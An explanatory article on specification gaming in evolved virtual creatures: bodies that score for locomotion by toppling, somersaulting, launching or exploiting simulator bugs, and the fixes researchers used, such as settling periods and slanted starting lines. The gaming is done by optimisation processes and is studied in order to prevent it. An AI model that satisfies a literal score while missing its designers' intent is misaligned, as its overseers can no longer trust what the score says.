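# Evolved creatures that score as movers without locomoting: falling, unfolding and other loopholes in fitness measurement

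## How a simulated creature is scored for moving

Evolved virtual creatures are simulated bodies whose shape and control system come from repeated mutation and selection rather than a human designer. A program places each creature in a simulated world with gravity and friction, or with water resistance, records its movement for some seconds and converts the record into a single score. Creatures with high scores produce offspring. Researchers have evolved walkers, swimmers and jumpers this way since the 1990s, and now also use the method to design robots. In several well-documented runs, the top scorers instead fell over, coasted after a single push or unfolded.

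The fitness function is the rule that turns a creature's behavior into a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, compares it to the judgment of a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. Unlike the breeder, who can see the animals, the program selects by score alone.

### The evolutionary loop

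Karl Sims evolved the best-known creatures of this kind in 1994. Each began as a genotype, a coded description that the program could copy and alter, in the form of a graph. Each node described one rigid block, including its size and the type of joint that attached it to its neighbor, and the connections between nodes determined where further blocks went. The nodes also contained small networks of artificial neurons, which used joint angles and contacts to set the forces at the joints. The program built a body and its controller from this description, then simulated and scored the creature.

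Sims typically kept 300 creatures at a time. The best fifth survived each round, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. Survivors with higher scores had more offspring. Four in ten offspring were copies of a single parent, and the rest combined two. Offspring then mutated at random, with small changes more common than drastic ones. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and each creature's trial lasted about 10 seconds of simulated time. A hundred generations come to about 24,000 trials, or up to 67 hours of simulated movement. The score alone decided which creatures bred during a run, and Sims looked at the winners when it was over.

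In 1999 and early 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt the system on ordinary PCs with almost the same settings. They report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that the fitness function was surprisingly hard to get right, even when they wanted only forward movement.

### What "how far did it move" leaves open

To measure how far a creature moved, the experimenter must first choose an evaluation window and a tracked point. The evaluation window is the stretch of simulated time that counts, here from 0 to T. The tracked point is the point on or in the body whose movement counts as the creature's movement, often the center of mass, which is the mass-weighted average position of all the parts. The horizontal position of the tracked point at time t is p(t), and u is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the experimenter wants the creature to move.

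For example, a simple crawler might consist of two equal blocks joined by a stretching link. In the first half of every second, the link lengthens and the front block slides 0.6 m forward while the rear block stays still. In the second half, the link shortens, the rear block moves forward 0.2 m, and the front block slips back 0.4 m. The center of mass therefore moves 0.3 m forward and then 0.1 m back, a gain of 0.2 m each second. The crawler repeats this for 10 seconds along a straight line 60 degrees away from u. The last column gives the scores of an identical crawler that reverses after 5 seconds and returns to its starting place.

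| Measure | Formula | Straight crawler | Crawler that turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net displacement | ‖p(T) − p(0)‖ | 2.0 m | 0 m |
| Displacement in the wanted direction | (p(T) − p(0)) · u | 1.0 m | 0 m |
| Greatest distance from the start | max over t of ‖p(t) − p(0)‖ | 2.1 m | 1.1 m |
| Path length L | sum of ‖p(t + Δt) − p(t)‖ over all time steps | 4.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Net speed | ‖p(T) − p(0)‖ / T | 0.2 m/s | 0 m/s |
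| Mean speed along the path | L / T | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

The straight crawler is the same in every row, but its measured distance ranges from 1 to 4 meters. Path length (L) also depends on how often the program records the crawler's position. With one reading per second, the program misses the backward slips and L drops from 4.0 m to 2.0 m.

The most ambiguous term here is "average speed." If the program averages velocity including its direction, forward and backward movements cancel, and the result is displacement divided by T. If it averages only the size of the velocity, every movement adds to the total, and the result is path length divided by T. The code for the two can differ by a single call to an absolute-value function.

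Current work uses several of these measures. *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems* (2026) offers plain net displacement as one option. Its other option multiplies a total distance by a bonus for heading toward a target, and since the bonus never falls below zero, a robot that walks directly away from the target loses the bonus but keeps its distance. Lan, van Hooft and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, combine more ingredients over a window of 60 seconds:

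F = E₃ · (E₁ / (δ + 1) − w · E₂)

Here δ is the angle between the wanted direction and the line from start to finish, E₁ stands for progress in the wanted direction, E₂ for the sideways miss, and w sets the penalty for missing. E₃ is net displacement divided by path length, which favors straight travel; the straight crawler would get 2.0/4.0, or one half. The published definition of E₁ is flawed because it multiplies net displacement by the cotangent of δ, whereas progress along u is net displacement times the cosine. The cotangent grows without limit as the angle shrinks, so a robot that crept one centimeter at an angle of 0.001 radian would get about 10 for the term E₁/(δ + 1), while a robot that walked two meters at 0.2 radian would get about 8. The robots did learn to walk to their targets, so either the program computed something else or no robot came close enough to a perfect heading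 for the flaw to matter.

Direction is also a problem when the program adds up distances from successive slices of the window. Taylor and Massey had to choose between counting movement in any direction within each slice, which put no pressure on creatures to travel straight, and counting movement in only one direction, which they would have to specify.

The score also depends on which point of the body is tracked. If measurement stops at 9.5 seconds, when the straight crawler's body is at full stretch, the front block has advanced 2.4 m, the center of mass 2.1 m and the rear block 1.8 m. Half a second later, all three have advanced 2.0 m. The difference is much larger for path length, with the front block covering 10 m over the full 10 seconds and the rear block 2 m.

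As for the clock, suppose a creature gets a single gain of G meters at the start, from whatever cause, and afterwards moves at a steady speed v in the same direction. Its net speed over the window is

(G + vT) / T = v + G/T.

A creature with G = 2.5 m that then lies still scores 0.25 m/s over 10 seconds, which beats the crawler's 0.2 m/s. Over 50 seconds it scores 0.05 m/s, well below the crawler. Taylor and Massey used windows between 10 and 50 seconds. A longer window made them more confident, though not certain, that a creature would keep moving, but it took more computing time for each of the hundreds of creatures in every generation. To save time, they also cut trials short. They eliminated any creature that had not moved at all after a third of the window, and any that by half time had covered less than a fifth of the full-window distance of the previous generation's weakest survivor.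 These checks are sensible, but they also favor creatures that move early.

Small details of how a trial starts and ends can affect which bodies score well. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, took 100 bodies from an earlier evolutionary experiment and trained new controllers for them by reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and reward. The reward at each step was forward velocity minus a small penalty for effort. Every trial began with the body's lowest point 15 to 25 centimeters above the floor, so each body first dropped for about a fifth of a second. Under one training rule, a trial ended when the torso sank below half its starting height; under another, a fall never ended the trial. Qiu and colleagues then tested all the controllers in the same way. The two rankings of the bodies had a correlation of only 0.21, whereas random variation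 between training runs alone would have given about 0.89. The rule for ending a training trial can therefore change which body appears best for walking. Because the rule varied only in training, the result concerns the whole protocol more than the scoring formula.

### Measurement loopholes and simulator bugs

Suppose the two-block creature no longer crawls. Its rear block stays still while its front block slides 0.6 m out and 0.6 m back every second. Its center of mass moves 0.3 m each way and after 10 seconds is back where it began. Its path length is 6.0 m, compared with 4.0 m for the crawler. If the fitness function is path length, or mean speed along the path, this creature scores 50% higher than the crawler.

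This is a measurement loophole, because the physics is right and the program computes the score as written, but the behavior is not the one the experimenter wanted. With a simulator bug, the physics itself is wrong, and the creature moves on "free energy" that no real body could have. Lehman and colleagues distinguish the two and give examples of both from Sims. His tall creatures that toppled for speed obeyed the laws of motion. Some of his swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that the simulator's simple method of calculating motion from one time step to the next became inaccurate, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. One test is whether the creature would keep its score in a perfect simulator, as the toppling creatures would but the twitching swimmers would not.

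Measurement loopholes are a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying a literal objective while missing what its designer wanted. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide such cases across machine learning into faults in the reward and faults in the environment. The designer generally has to change what earns reward in the first case, and fix bugs or enforce previously unstated constraints in the second. The boundary is fuzzy, they write, because reward and environment together define the task. A creature that starts a trial in a precarious pose could fit either group, since the score counts its fall and the set-up permits the pose. Researchers have tried repairs to each.

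Experimenters have a reason to limit the detail in a fitness function. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved controllers for small educational robots, uses Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's distinction between explicit functions, which reward particular aspects of a behavior, and implicit ones, which measure only the outcome. Explicit functions guide the search but can impose the designer's own solution. Taylor and Massey supposed that a careful enough function could detect every unwanted behavior, but they had built their system to produce creatures from a high-level request, and a long list of prohibitions would have defeated that purpose.

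### Why an evolving body makes it harder

Loopholes also turn up when the body is fixed and only the controller evolves. But then every competitor has the same starting height, length and weight, so these traits contribute much the same amount to each score. In co-design, where the program optimizes body and controller together, mutation can change these traits. If a taller body falls faster, or a longer one unfolds farther, selection can act on height and length directly. A score chosen for a creature of ordinary proportions then applies to every shape the genotype can describe.

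Once a loophole has taken over a population, escaping it can be difficult because a high-scoring trick is often a local optimum, meaning that small changes only make it worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Suppose a stiff creature shuffles 1.0 m. Adding a hinge makes it flop about and cover only 0.4 m, adding a rhythmic signal to its joints without the hinge gets it 0.9 m, and adding both lets it stride 3.0 m. Either change alone lowers the score, so creatures with only one tend to die out before the other appears. If each change independently appears in one in a thousand offspring, both appear together in one in a million. A run the size of Sims's produces about 24,000 offspring, so the chance of getting a creature with both changes this way is about 2 percent.

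Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, measured such a landscape almost in full. Their simulated soft robots fit on a three-by-three grid, where each cell is either empty or filled with one of four materials. Mertan and Cheney evolved a controller for each of the 1,305,840 workable bodies this allows. They counted a body as a local maximum if no change to a single cell led to a better one. On average, a body was 1.93 changes from the nearest local maximum and 7.08 from the best body, so a search that accepts only improvements will usually stop before it reaches the best body.

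Mertan and Cheney then let three standard evolutionary algorithms search bodies and controllers together, with 100 runs each. Only 17, 22 and 13 of those runs reached the top 30 percent of the fitness range. Many did not reach even a local maximum among bodies, since 78, 38 and 57 runs ended on a body that could be improved by changing a single cell. This happened because a controller tuned to the old body usually works badly in the altered one, so the new body scores poorly and is discarded before its controller can adapt. When Mertan and Cheney gave the search each body's best known score instead, it found good bodies consistently and with less computation.

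The study was not about falls or other tricks, but its result suggests why such tricks might be hard to eliminate. A gait depends on a close match between body and controller, and most changes to the body spoil it. A stiff tower that tips over needs hardly any control, so its slightly taller offspring will still tip over.

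## Sims's walkers that grew tall and fell over

The best-known measurement loophole of this kind comes from Karl Sims's attempts to evolve walking creatures. Some of them earned high scores by falling over, which turned their initial height into horizontal distance or speed. Two accounts come from Sims himself, one in his 1994 paper for SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, and the other in a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, which he co-authored. Most of the details that people now repeat appear only in the 2018 account.

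### The two accounts

In 1994, Sims wrote two sentences about the falling creatures. He scored walking by speed, ignoring the vertical part of the velocity. He added that on land it "can be necessary" to prevent creatures from reaching high speeds by simply falling over, and he described a way to do it. The remark sounds as if it came from experience, but he did not describe the creatures' bodies, including their height, or say how many runs had produced them.

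The land creatures that Sims chose to present moved by means other than falling. Many shuffled or hobbled fairly fast. Some pushed or pulled themselves forward like inchworms, some crawled or walked on leg-like parts, and some hopped. Others rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air.

Lehman and colleagues give a fuller account, in which the falling creatures came first. When Sims first tried to evolve locomotion on land, he scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over when the simulation began. Some turned somersaults, which prolonged their horizontal movement. A figure shows one of them starting upright and then tumbling, and the text links to a video. Sims had to give each creature time to use up the potential energy of its initial stance before he counted its movement.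 His method for doing this appears only in the 1994 paper, not in the 2018 account.

The story was published 24 years after the event, which calls for some caution, but the evidence is fairly good because the organizers of the collection asked researchers for first-hand accounts and made the contributors of each selected story co-authors. The pictures also support the descriptions of tall bodies and somersaults. Neither account gives the height or speed of any falling creature, or the number of runs in which falling creatures won.

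### How the story changed in retelling

In *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics*, Chaumont and Adami (2011) evolved legged creatures that had to reach simulated food. They credited Sims with describing bodies that cover some distance just by falling over, without using their brains. They did not mention tall bodies, which fits Sims's 1994 wording, but they added the detail about brains themselves.

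After the 2018 collection, retellings focused on height. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) drew on researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples. It reported that an algorithm for producing fast creatures "merely spawned very tall creatures" that fell over. The article omits the somersaults, and "merely" makes the fall sound like the project's outcome. In both of Sims's accounts, falling was a problem he fixed, and his runs did produce walkers.

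In another version of the story, the creatures reach a target by falling onto it, and the experimenter responds by making taller creatures start farther away. This version merges the walking runs with Sims's contests for control of a cube, in which he did start taller creatures farther back. The walking score had no target, and his fix for it did not change where the creatures started.

Sims's co-authorship and the pictures make it unlikely that the height was borrowed from the contests, where tall creatures also fell over. A programmer working independently evolved a tall creature that fell over too, at about the time Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system. *Genetic Robots* (2006) is the programmer's personal account of the project, which began around 1999 and used two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs. Some of the springs contracted rhythmically and acted as muscles. The first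 fitness function measured how well a robot got from one side of a room to the other, and the winner was "one tall stick that fell over." This result also rests on testimony, because the programmer could not get the program to evolve the stick again seven years later and reconstructed its animation by hand.

### Why height pays

A thin, uniform rod is the simplest model of a tall creature. It has height h, stands on one end and leans very slightly in the wanted direction. Friction holds its lower end in place. At the start, the center of mass is h/2 above the base. When the rod lies flat, the center of mass is h/2 in front of the base. The fall has moved it h/2 horizontally, and if the rod then lies still until the end of an evaluation window of length T,

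mean horizontal speed = (h/2) / T = h / (2T).

The peak speed follows from conservation of energy. Let θ be the angle between the rod and the vertical, m its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and ω the rate at which the rod turns about its base. By the time it reaches angle θ, the center of mass has dropped by (h/2)(1 − cos θ). The energy released has gone into rotation, and a uniform rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia of mh²/3. Therefore

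½ · (mh²/3) · ω² = mg · (h/2) · (1 − cos θ), which gives ω² = 3g(1 − cos θ)/h.

The center of mass travels on a circle of radius h/2, and the horizontal part of its speed is

v = (h/2) · ω · cos θ, so v² = (3gh/4) · (1 − cos θ) · cos² θ.

The horizontal speed v of the rod's center of mass is zero when the rod stands upright, because it is not yet moving, and zero again when the rod lands, because by then it is moving straight down. For a rod of length h, the speed peaks at cos θ = 2/3, about 48 degrees from the vertical, where v = √(gh)/3.

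A 10 m rod that falls over during a 10-second window has a mean speed of 0.5 m/s and a peak speed of 3.3 m/s. A crawler that moves at a steady 0.2 m/s for the whole window scores less than half as much. The sizes are illustrative, since nobody has published the heights of Sims's creatures.

| Height of rod | Distance gained | Mean speed over 10 s | Mean speed over 50 s | Peak horizontal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
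| 2 m | 1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.02 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 3.3 m/s |
| 20 m | 10 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 4.7 m/s |

In a 10-second test, a 4 m rod that falls over scores the same as the crawler. In a 50-second test, the rod would have to be 20 m tall to do so. A longer test therefore helps, but only until bodies evolve to be tall enough to match the crawler again.

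The rod needs enough time to fall. A 10 m rod that leans by one degree takes about 4.3 seconds to reach the ground, well within the window, and the lean shortens the 5 m its center of mass travels by only 9 cm. In *Genetic Robots*, the programmer wondered why a tall triangular robot started upright when starting at a slant would have taken it farther in the time. Part of the answer may be that a rod that starts at 30 degrees already has its center of mass 2.5 m forward, so only the other 2.5 m counts. Selection favors a body that starts as upright as it can while still reaching the ground in time.

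Assuming that the base stays in place slightly understates the tower's movement. Once the rod tips past 48 degrees, a fixed base slows its horizontal movement. Friction cannot hold the base in place for the whole fall, because the rod presses less and less on the ground as it tips. If the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the greatest possible friction force to the pressing force, is above about 0.37, the base holds past 48 degrees and then slips forward. The rod then keeps some of its speed and slides a little after landing. On a more slippery floor, the base slips backward early in the fall and the rod gains less.

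Somersaults can add much more distance. At its peak horizontal speed, the rod has only one ninth of its initial potential energy in horizontal movement. A rigid rod that lands flat loses nearly all the rest, but a body that rolls on after landing can use some of it. If a 10 m creature rolled on at 3.3 m/s for one more second, its mean speed would rise from 0.5 to 0.83 m/s.

### Ignoring vertical movement does not help

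Both accounts describe a score that excluded vertical movement, since Sims ignored vertical velocity and Lehman and colleagues refer to ground velocity. This rule stops a creature from scoring by dropping straight down or bouncing on the spot. A toppling creature can still score because friction with the ground pushes its base sideways, which moves its center of mass forward as it falls.

Ignoring vertical movement takes little away from the score of a falling 10 m rod. The rod's center of mass follows a quarter circle 7.9 m long and is moving downward at 8.6 m/s just before impact. If vertical movement counted, its mean speed along that path would be 0.79 m/s. The rod still scores 0.5 m/s for the 5 m its center of mass moves horizontally.

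A more careful definition of average speed would not help either. The rod moves in only one direction, so its horizontal net displacement, path length and greatest distance from the start are all 5 m. If the score counts only one direction, the tower has to lean that way.

### Why evolution reached towers so easily

Sims's genotypes made tall, stiff bodies easy to produce. One number set how many times a block could repeat in a chain, so a single mutation could add a block to a tower, and the blocks could be joined rigidly. Other mutations changed a block's size in proportion to its current size, so a 10 m block could grow by 1 m as easily as a 1 m block could grow by 10 cm. Sims rejected creatures with too many parts, but this didn't rule out towers because they need very few.

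Walking also became harder with size. The force a joint could exert was proportional to the cross-sectional area of the parts it connected, while weight grew with volume. Doubling every dimension of a creature made its joints four times as strong and its body eight times as heavy. This was a serious handicap for walking, but a tall creature could fall without using its joints, and doubling its height doubled the distance it gained by falling.

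Selection could then spread the trick quickly. Suppose one 10 m tower appears among Sims's 60 survivors and the other 59 all crawl at 0.2 m/s. Since survivors had offspring in proportion to their scores, the tower would have about 10 and each crawler about 4. Even if only half the towers' offspring kept the towering form, there would be more than 60 towers after three rounds of breeding. Towers would then fill all 60 survivor places, leaving no crawlers to breed.

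Chaumont and Adami excluded falling bodies from their own runs for the same reason. Such bodies are much more likely to arise by chance than creatures with cyclic, coordinated movements, and they keep efficient gaits from evolving. In *Genetic Robots*, the programmer likewise concluded that the real problem with simple cheating machines was that they outcompeted more interesting ones that started out slow. A tower only has to outscore the first clumsy walkers, because good ones have not evolved yet.

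### Sims's settling period, step by step

Sims removed the advantage with a settling period, which is simulated time before scoring begins, in which the body comes to rest with its joint motors off. His version also did without friction:

1. The program places the creature in the simulated world, at rest.
2. It sets friction to zero and turns off all the forces that the creature's controller can exert at the joints.
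3. It runs the physics until the height of the center of mass reaches a stable minimum.
4. It restores friction and the joint forces, and the test of walking begins.

During the settling period, only gravity and the pressure of the floor act on the creature from outside. Both are vertical, because the floor is level. If M is the creature's total mass and V the horizontal velocity of its center of mass, then

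M · dV/dt = total horizontal force from outside = 0.

V therefore keeps its initial value, which is zero for a creature that starts at rest. The creature's center of mass can then move only straight up and down, however its body folds, bounces or tips over. When the 10 m rod falls on such a floor, its base slides 5 m backward, its top comes down 5 m ahead, and its center of mass lands directly below where it began. The rod loses potential energy without gaining horizontal momentum.

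Sims's program also removed friction so that the fall could not give a creature horizontal speed. Letting the tower fall on an ordinary floor and measuring distance from where it came to rest would also exclude the 5 m, but a creature that somersaults may not come to rest. The program checked the height of the center of mass, which stays constant when a round body rolls across a level floor. With friction, such a body would pass the check while traveling at several meters per second and carry that speed into the scored part of the trial.

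Removing friction also lets more bodies collapse. Two stiff legs that lean against each other like the sides of a tent can stand on a rough floor, but their feet slide apart on a frictionless one.

Turning off the joint forces serves a separate purpose. These forces act between parts of the body in equal and opposite pairs, so without friction they could not move the center of mass sideways. But they could hold the body up and delay its fall, or set a limb spinning that would push against the floor and drive the creature forward once friction returned.

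A small loophole remains, because a creature's parts can still be moving when its height is stable. Two parts may be sliding in opposite directions with zero total momentum when friction returns. The lighter part moves faster and takes longer to stop, which can shift the center of mass. This shift should be small compared with a 5 m fall.

The procedure puts creatures that depend on standing at a disadvantage. A body that has to be upright to walk starts the test collapsed on the floor, unless it can balance with limp joints and no friction. It must then get up or crawl. Sims did get creatures with leg-like parts, so the procedure did not rule out legs, but it probably favored bodies that move well from a low, sprawling position.

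### Towers that settle upright

A stable minimum can be higher than the lowest position the body can reach. A rectangular block 10 m tall and 2 m wide stands securely on its end, with its center of mass 5 m up. Tipping it over an edge requires raising the center of mass by about 10 cm. After that the block falls by itself, and its center of mass drops by about 4.1 m. Small disturbances die away, so the tower is still upright when the settling period ends and keeps nearly all its potential energy.

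If the creature's own motors tip the block after scoring begins, the block's center of mass moves even farther than the thin rod's. It starts 1 m behind the edge the block pivots on and ends 5 m in front of it, a total of 6 m, or a mean speed of 0.6 m/s over 10 seconds.

A motorized hinge near the bottom of the tower would be limp during settling, and everything above it would probably fall over before the fall could count. The tower would therefore have to be rigid, with a separate arm that hung loosely from its side or top until the motors came on. If the arm lifted one lower edge of the tower, it would have to carry half the tower's weight, which might be too much for the joint. A heavy arm near the top could instead swing in rhythm and rock the tower a little farther each time. Some of Sims's walkers did rock themselves forward by wagging an appendage, so evolution could produce both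 the body part and the movement.

All this is reasoning from mechanics. Neither of Sims's accounts reports a creature that waited out the settling period and then tipped itself over.

A program's test for whether the height is stable has a similar weakness. A 10 m rod that leans only a tenth of a degree lowers its center of mass by about a quarter of a millimeter in the first second, even on a frictionless floor. A program that treated one second without visible change as proof of rest would start scoring while the rod was still upright. It could avoid this by waiting longer or giving each body a small push.

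Chaumont and Adami took a more active precaution. They put each new creature through a series of activations and deactivations before they started timing it. They said this was meant to stop bodies from gaining distance by falling, without using their brains. If the activations switch on the joint motors, the procedure should also make many towers that can tip themselves fall before timing starts. It is the closest published procedure to a remedy for such towers, but Chaumont and Adami do not report that any tower had first survived a plain settling period.

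Chaumont and Adami's results show that preparation before timing starts cannot exclude every ballistic trick. Some of their creatures still used violent motor impulses to throw themselves into the air. These jumpers hopped at random, covered more ground than their competitors and sometimes landed on or near the food. The researchers found that an unusually high score early in a run usually indicated a bad strategy.

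Their fitness function also favored steady movement, but this alone would not have stopped towers. At its core is a product over all time steps, each lasting 0.02 seconds:

W = (1 + d₁) · (1 + d₂) · (1 + d₃) · …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the number of meters the creature moves closer to the food in each step. For a given total distance and number of steps, the product is largest when all the steps are equal. In the 10-second illustration, a creature that covers 5 m at a constant speed scores about 145, a 10 m rod that topples toward the food scores about 133 if the program tracks its midpoint, and the crawler that covers 2 m scores about 7. Uneven movement lowers the rod's score by only 8 percent, far too little to offset the extra distance it covers compared with the crawler.

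### Leaving the fall out of the score

In *Genetic Robots*, the programmer tried several other changes before finding one that produced a walker. After the tall stick, the programmer scored robots on the time they needed to touch one wall and then the other, and the winner was a very wide robot that collapsed against both. The programmer then removed the walls and scored distance, and a pogo stick won. It relied partly on a simulator bug that made its heavy top fall too slowly. When the programmer fixed the bug and brought the walls back, the pogo stick became unstable. It started as far to the right as possible and ended up flat on the left.

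The programmer finally solved the problem by ignoring the beginning of the trial. The whole distance counted in the first few generations, but as the run went on, the program excluded up to the first half of it. By the second half of the simulation, the pogo stick was lying flat on the ground, so other machines could compete with it. The run then produced the walking robot the programmer had wanted.

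This remedy needs no special physics, but its simplest form, which scores only the second half of the trial, depends on when the creature falls. The 10 m rod that leans by one degree lands after 4.3 seconds and scores nothing between 5 and 10 seconds. If it leans by only a tenth of a degree, it lands after 6.2 seconds. It then moves about 3.2 m in the scored half, for a mean speed of 0.63 m/s, which is higher than its score over the full window. Mutation could produce this delay by making the starting pose more nearly vertical. Sims's rule does not have this weakness as long as the program really waits for the tower to come down.

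The programmer also suggested, but did not try, scoring only a tenth of each trial and changing the tenth with every generation. The tower's average score would stay the same, because all its movement would still fall in one tenth or another. But the tower would have to survive selection in every generation. With the one-degree lean and a 10-second trial, the rod would outscore the steady crawler in only four of the ten tenths. In five of the others, it would already be lying on the ground and would score zero.

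## Creatures that gain from how they are placed at the start

A body can score points before its joints do anything because of how the program places it at the start of a trial, as the pogo stick in *Genetic Robots* did. A tall body that starts near a target can topple onto it. A body that starts in the air or with overlapping parts gains speed that doesn't come from its joints. Karl Sims described guards against toppling and overlaps in his second 1994 paper, which was about creatures that compete in pairs.

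### The contest for a cube

In Sims's contests, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had 8 seconds to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube, one creature scored

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and its opponent scored 2 − f₁. A creature could therefore gain by getting close to the cube or by keeping its opponent away. The program measured each distance from the center of the cube to the nearest point on the creature's surface. If both creatures touched the cube, the one that surrounded it more won.

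Tracking this point favors tall creatures. When a rod topples around a fixed base, its center of mass moves forward by only half its height, but its tip lands a full height in front of the base. Suppose two creatures start 4 m from the center of a cube 1 m wide. One is a thin rod, 4 m tall, leaning one degree toward the cube. It falls in less than 3 seconds and comes to rest on the cube, with its tip about 0.6 m from the center. The other crawls at 0.2 m/s and is still 2.4 m from the center when time runs out. The rod scores about 1.6 and the crawler about 0.4.

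The arena also made it easy to fall toward the cube. The program turned one of the two creatures by 180 degrees, so the cube was always in the same direction relative to each creature's body. A tower built to lean that way would fall toward the cube from either side.

Sims called falling onto the cube an "inelegant strategy" and designed the start of the contest to discourage it. He did not describe a run in which a creature won by falling, although some retellings say that exceptionally tall creatures evolved and won this way. Falling would certainly have helped early in a run, since some species took many generations to reach the cube.

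### The slanted starting line

Before each contest, Sims's program simulated gravity on the creature's body until it settled into a stable position. The program then wedged the body against both the ground and a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, which made taller creatures start farther back.

If the plane meets the ground at a distance D from the center of the cube and rises at an angle α, the space beneath it is x · tan α high at a distance x behind that line. An upright rod of height h fits only where this space is at least h high. Therefore

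starting distance of the rod = D + h / tan α

distance of its tip after falling = D + h / tan α − h.

The last two terms cancel when tan α = 1, which means an angle of 45 degrees. The tip then lands exactly on the line where the plane meets the ground, however tall the rod is. On a steeper plane, extra height still brings the tip closer to the cube. On a shallower one, extra height leaves it farther away. For a 4 m rod, the numbers are:

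| Angle of the plane | Rod starts behind the line by | Where its tip lands |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 6.9 m | 2.9 m short of the line |
| 45° | 4.0 m | on the line |
| 60° | 2.3 m | 1.7 m past the line |
| 75° | 1.1 m | 2.9 m past the line |
| 90° (an ordinary starting line) | 0 m | 4.0 m past the line |

Sims described his plane as diagonal but gave no angle. If it rose at 45 degrees from a line 4 m from the center of the cube, the 4 m rod would start 8 m away and its tip would land 4 m away. A crawler 20 cm tall would start 4.2 m away and finish at 2.6 m. The crawler would now win, scoring about 1.2 to the rod's 0.8. An 8 m rod would do no better than the 4 m one.

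The 45-degree result assumes that the body falls once around a fixed base. If the floor had no friction, the base would slide backward and the tip would land only h/2 closer to the cube than the rod's starting point. A plane of about 63 degrees would then cancel the advantage. A body that rolls on after it lands would still gain an advantage at 45 degrees, so the plane would have to be shallower to cancel that.

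A thin rod falls while the program relaxes its body, before it enters the starting zone, so the fall brings it no closer to the cube. A block 10 m tall and 2 m wide can stay upright while it is relaxed, as it can in the settling period of the walking test, but the 45-degree slant of the starting line makes it start 10 m back. If it then uses its motors to tip itself over, its top lands on the line. The contest was therefore better protected than the walking test against towers that settle upright.

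This handicap works in the contest because the score measures distance to a fixed object. It would not have helped in the walking test, where the score measures movement from the creature's own starting point, so a tower that starts 10 m farther back still gets full credit for its fall.

The slanted line also puts walking creatures at a disadvantage. At 45 degrees, a walker 1 m tall starts 1 m behind the line, and at 0.2 m/s it needs 5 of the 8 seconds to reach it. A low body starts only slightly behind the line, however long it is. For example, a 4 m arm could lie flat on the ground, pointing away from the cube, and then swing over its hinge to land almost 4 m in front of the line.

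Some of Sims's creatures extended arms onto the cube, which was a legitimate way to win. Others reached out while falling forward and landed on top of it, so his precautions had not eliminated falling altogether. The falling creatures probably used their joints to raise or push themselves first, because gravity had already brought their relaxed bodies to rest, but Sims did not analyze their movements.

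Competition may also have made towers less likely to evolve. When Sims played the best creatures from different runs against each other, the overall winner knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. A tower that had already fallen could do little against such an opponent. A walking test has no opponent, so a tower keeps the distance it gains by falling.

### Bodies that start with overlapping parts

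A genotype can describe a body in which two limbs occupy the same space. Many simulators push overlapping objects apart with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap, like a compressed spring. If the spring has stiffness k, an overlap of depth x stores ½kx² of energy.

This energy is tiny in ordinary contact. With a spring stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, a 1 kg block at rest on the ground sinks in by about 1 mm and stores about 0.005 joules. If the same block starts 10 cm deep in the ground, the spring holds 50 joules, which is about 10,000 times as much and enough to throw the block about 5 m into the air.

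Like the forces at the joints, the repulsion between two overlapping parts can't move the body's center of mass by itself. It can still raise a score if the tracked point is on one of the parts, and it can drive the whole body forward if one part pushes against the ground as it flies back.

This kind of launch is closer to a simulator bug than to toppling, because no real body could start with two solid limbs in the same place. The collision formula may work well for every contact during normal movement and still release a lot of energy when limbs start out overlapping.

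Both of Sims's 1994 papers describe a check for overlapping body parts. Before testing a creature, the program ran a short simulation in which collision forces pushed intersecting parts apart. If parts still overlapped afterwards, the creature received a fitness of zero. Parts that shared a joint were exempt because they needed some overlap to move freely. Sims presented this as a simple viability check and did not report that any creature had gained from an overlap.

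Miconi and Channon, in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, used a stricter rule when they rebuilt Sims's system. If two non-adjacent limbs intersected, their program rejected the offspring and generated new ones until it had a viable one. Such limbs therefore did not overlap when the trial began, so there was no overlap for collision forces to act on.

Their physics settings would also have made most overlaps fairly harmless. One setting, ERP, is the fraction of an overlap that the physics engine tries to remove in a single time step. Miconi and Channon set it to 0.015 and used steps of 0.01 seconds. A 10 cm overlap would then separate at about

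0.015 × 0.1 m / 0.01 s = 0.15 m/s,

which could raise a body by only about a millimeter. With an ERP of 0.2, the speed would be 2 m/s and the body could rise 20 cm.

Another way to prevent these launches is to ignore collisions between parts of the same creature. Framsticks, a free program for evolving creatures made of sticks, does this in its faster simulation mode, as Komosinski and Ulatowski explain in *Framsticks*. The program's more accurate mode can detect these collisions, but users can switch this off. The drawback of ignoring them is that limbs can pass through each other, which no real robot could copy.

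Virtual Life, a program by the biologist Tom Ray, also ignores collisions by default. *The Options Menu*, a page of its manual, describes a strict setting that checks the boxes' actual shapes and prevents them from overlapping unless they share a joint. The page warns that this setting "tends to cause creatures to explode." It doesn't explain why, but strong forces between boxes that already overlap would have this effect.

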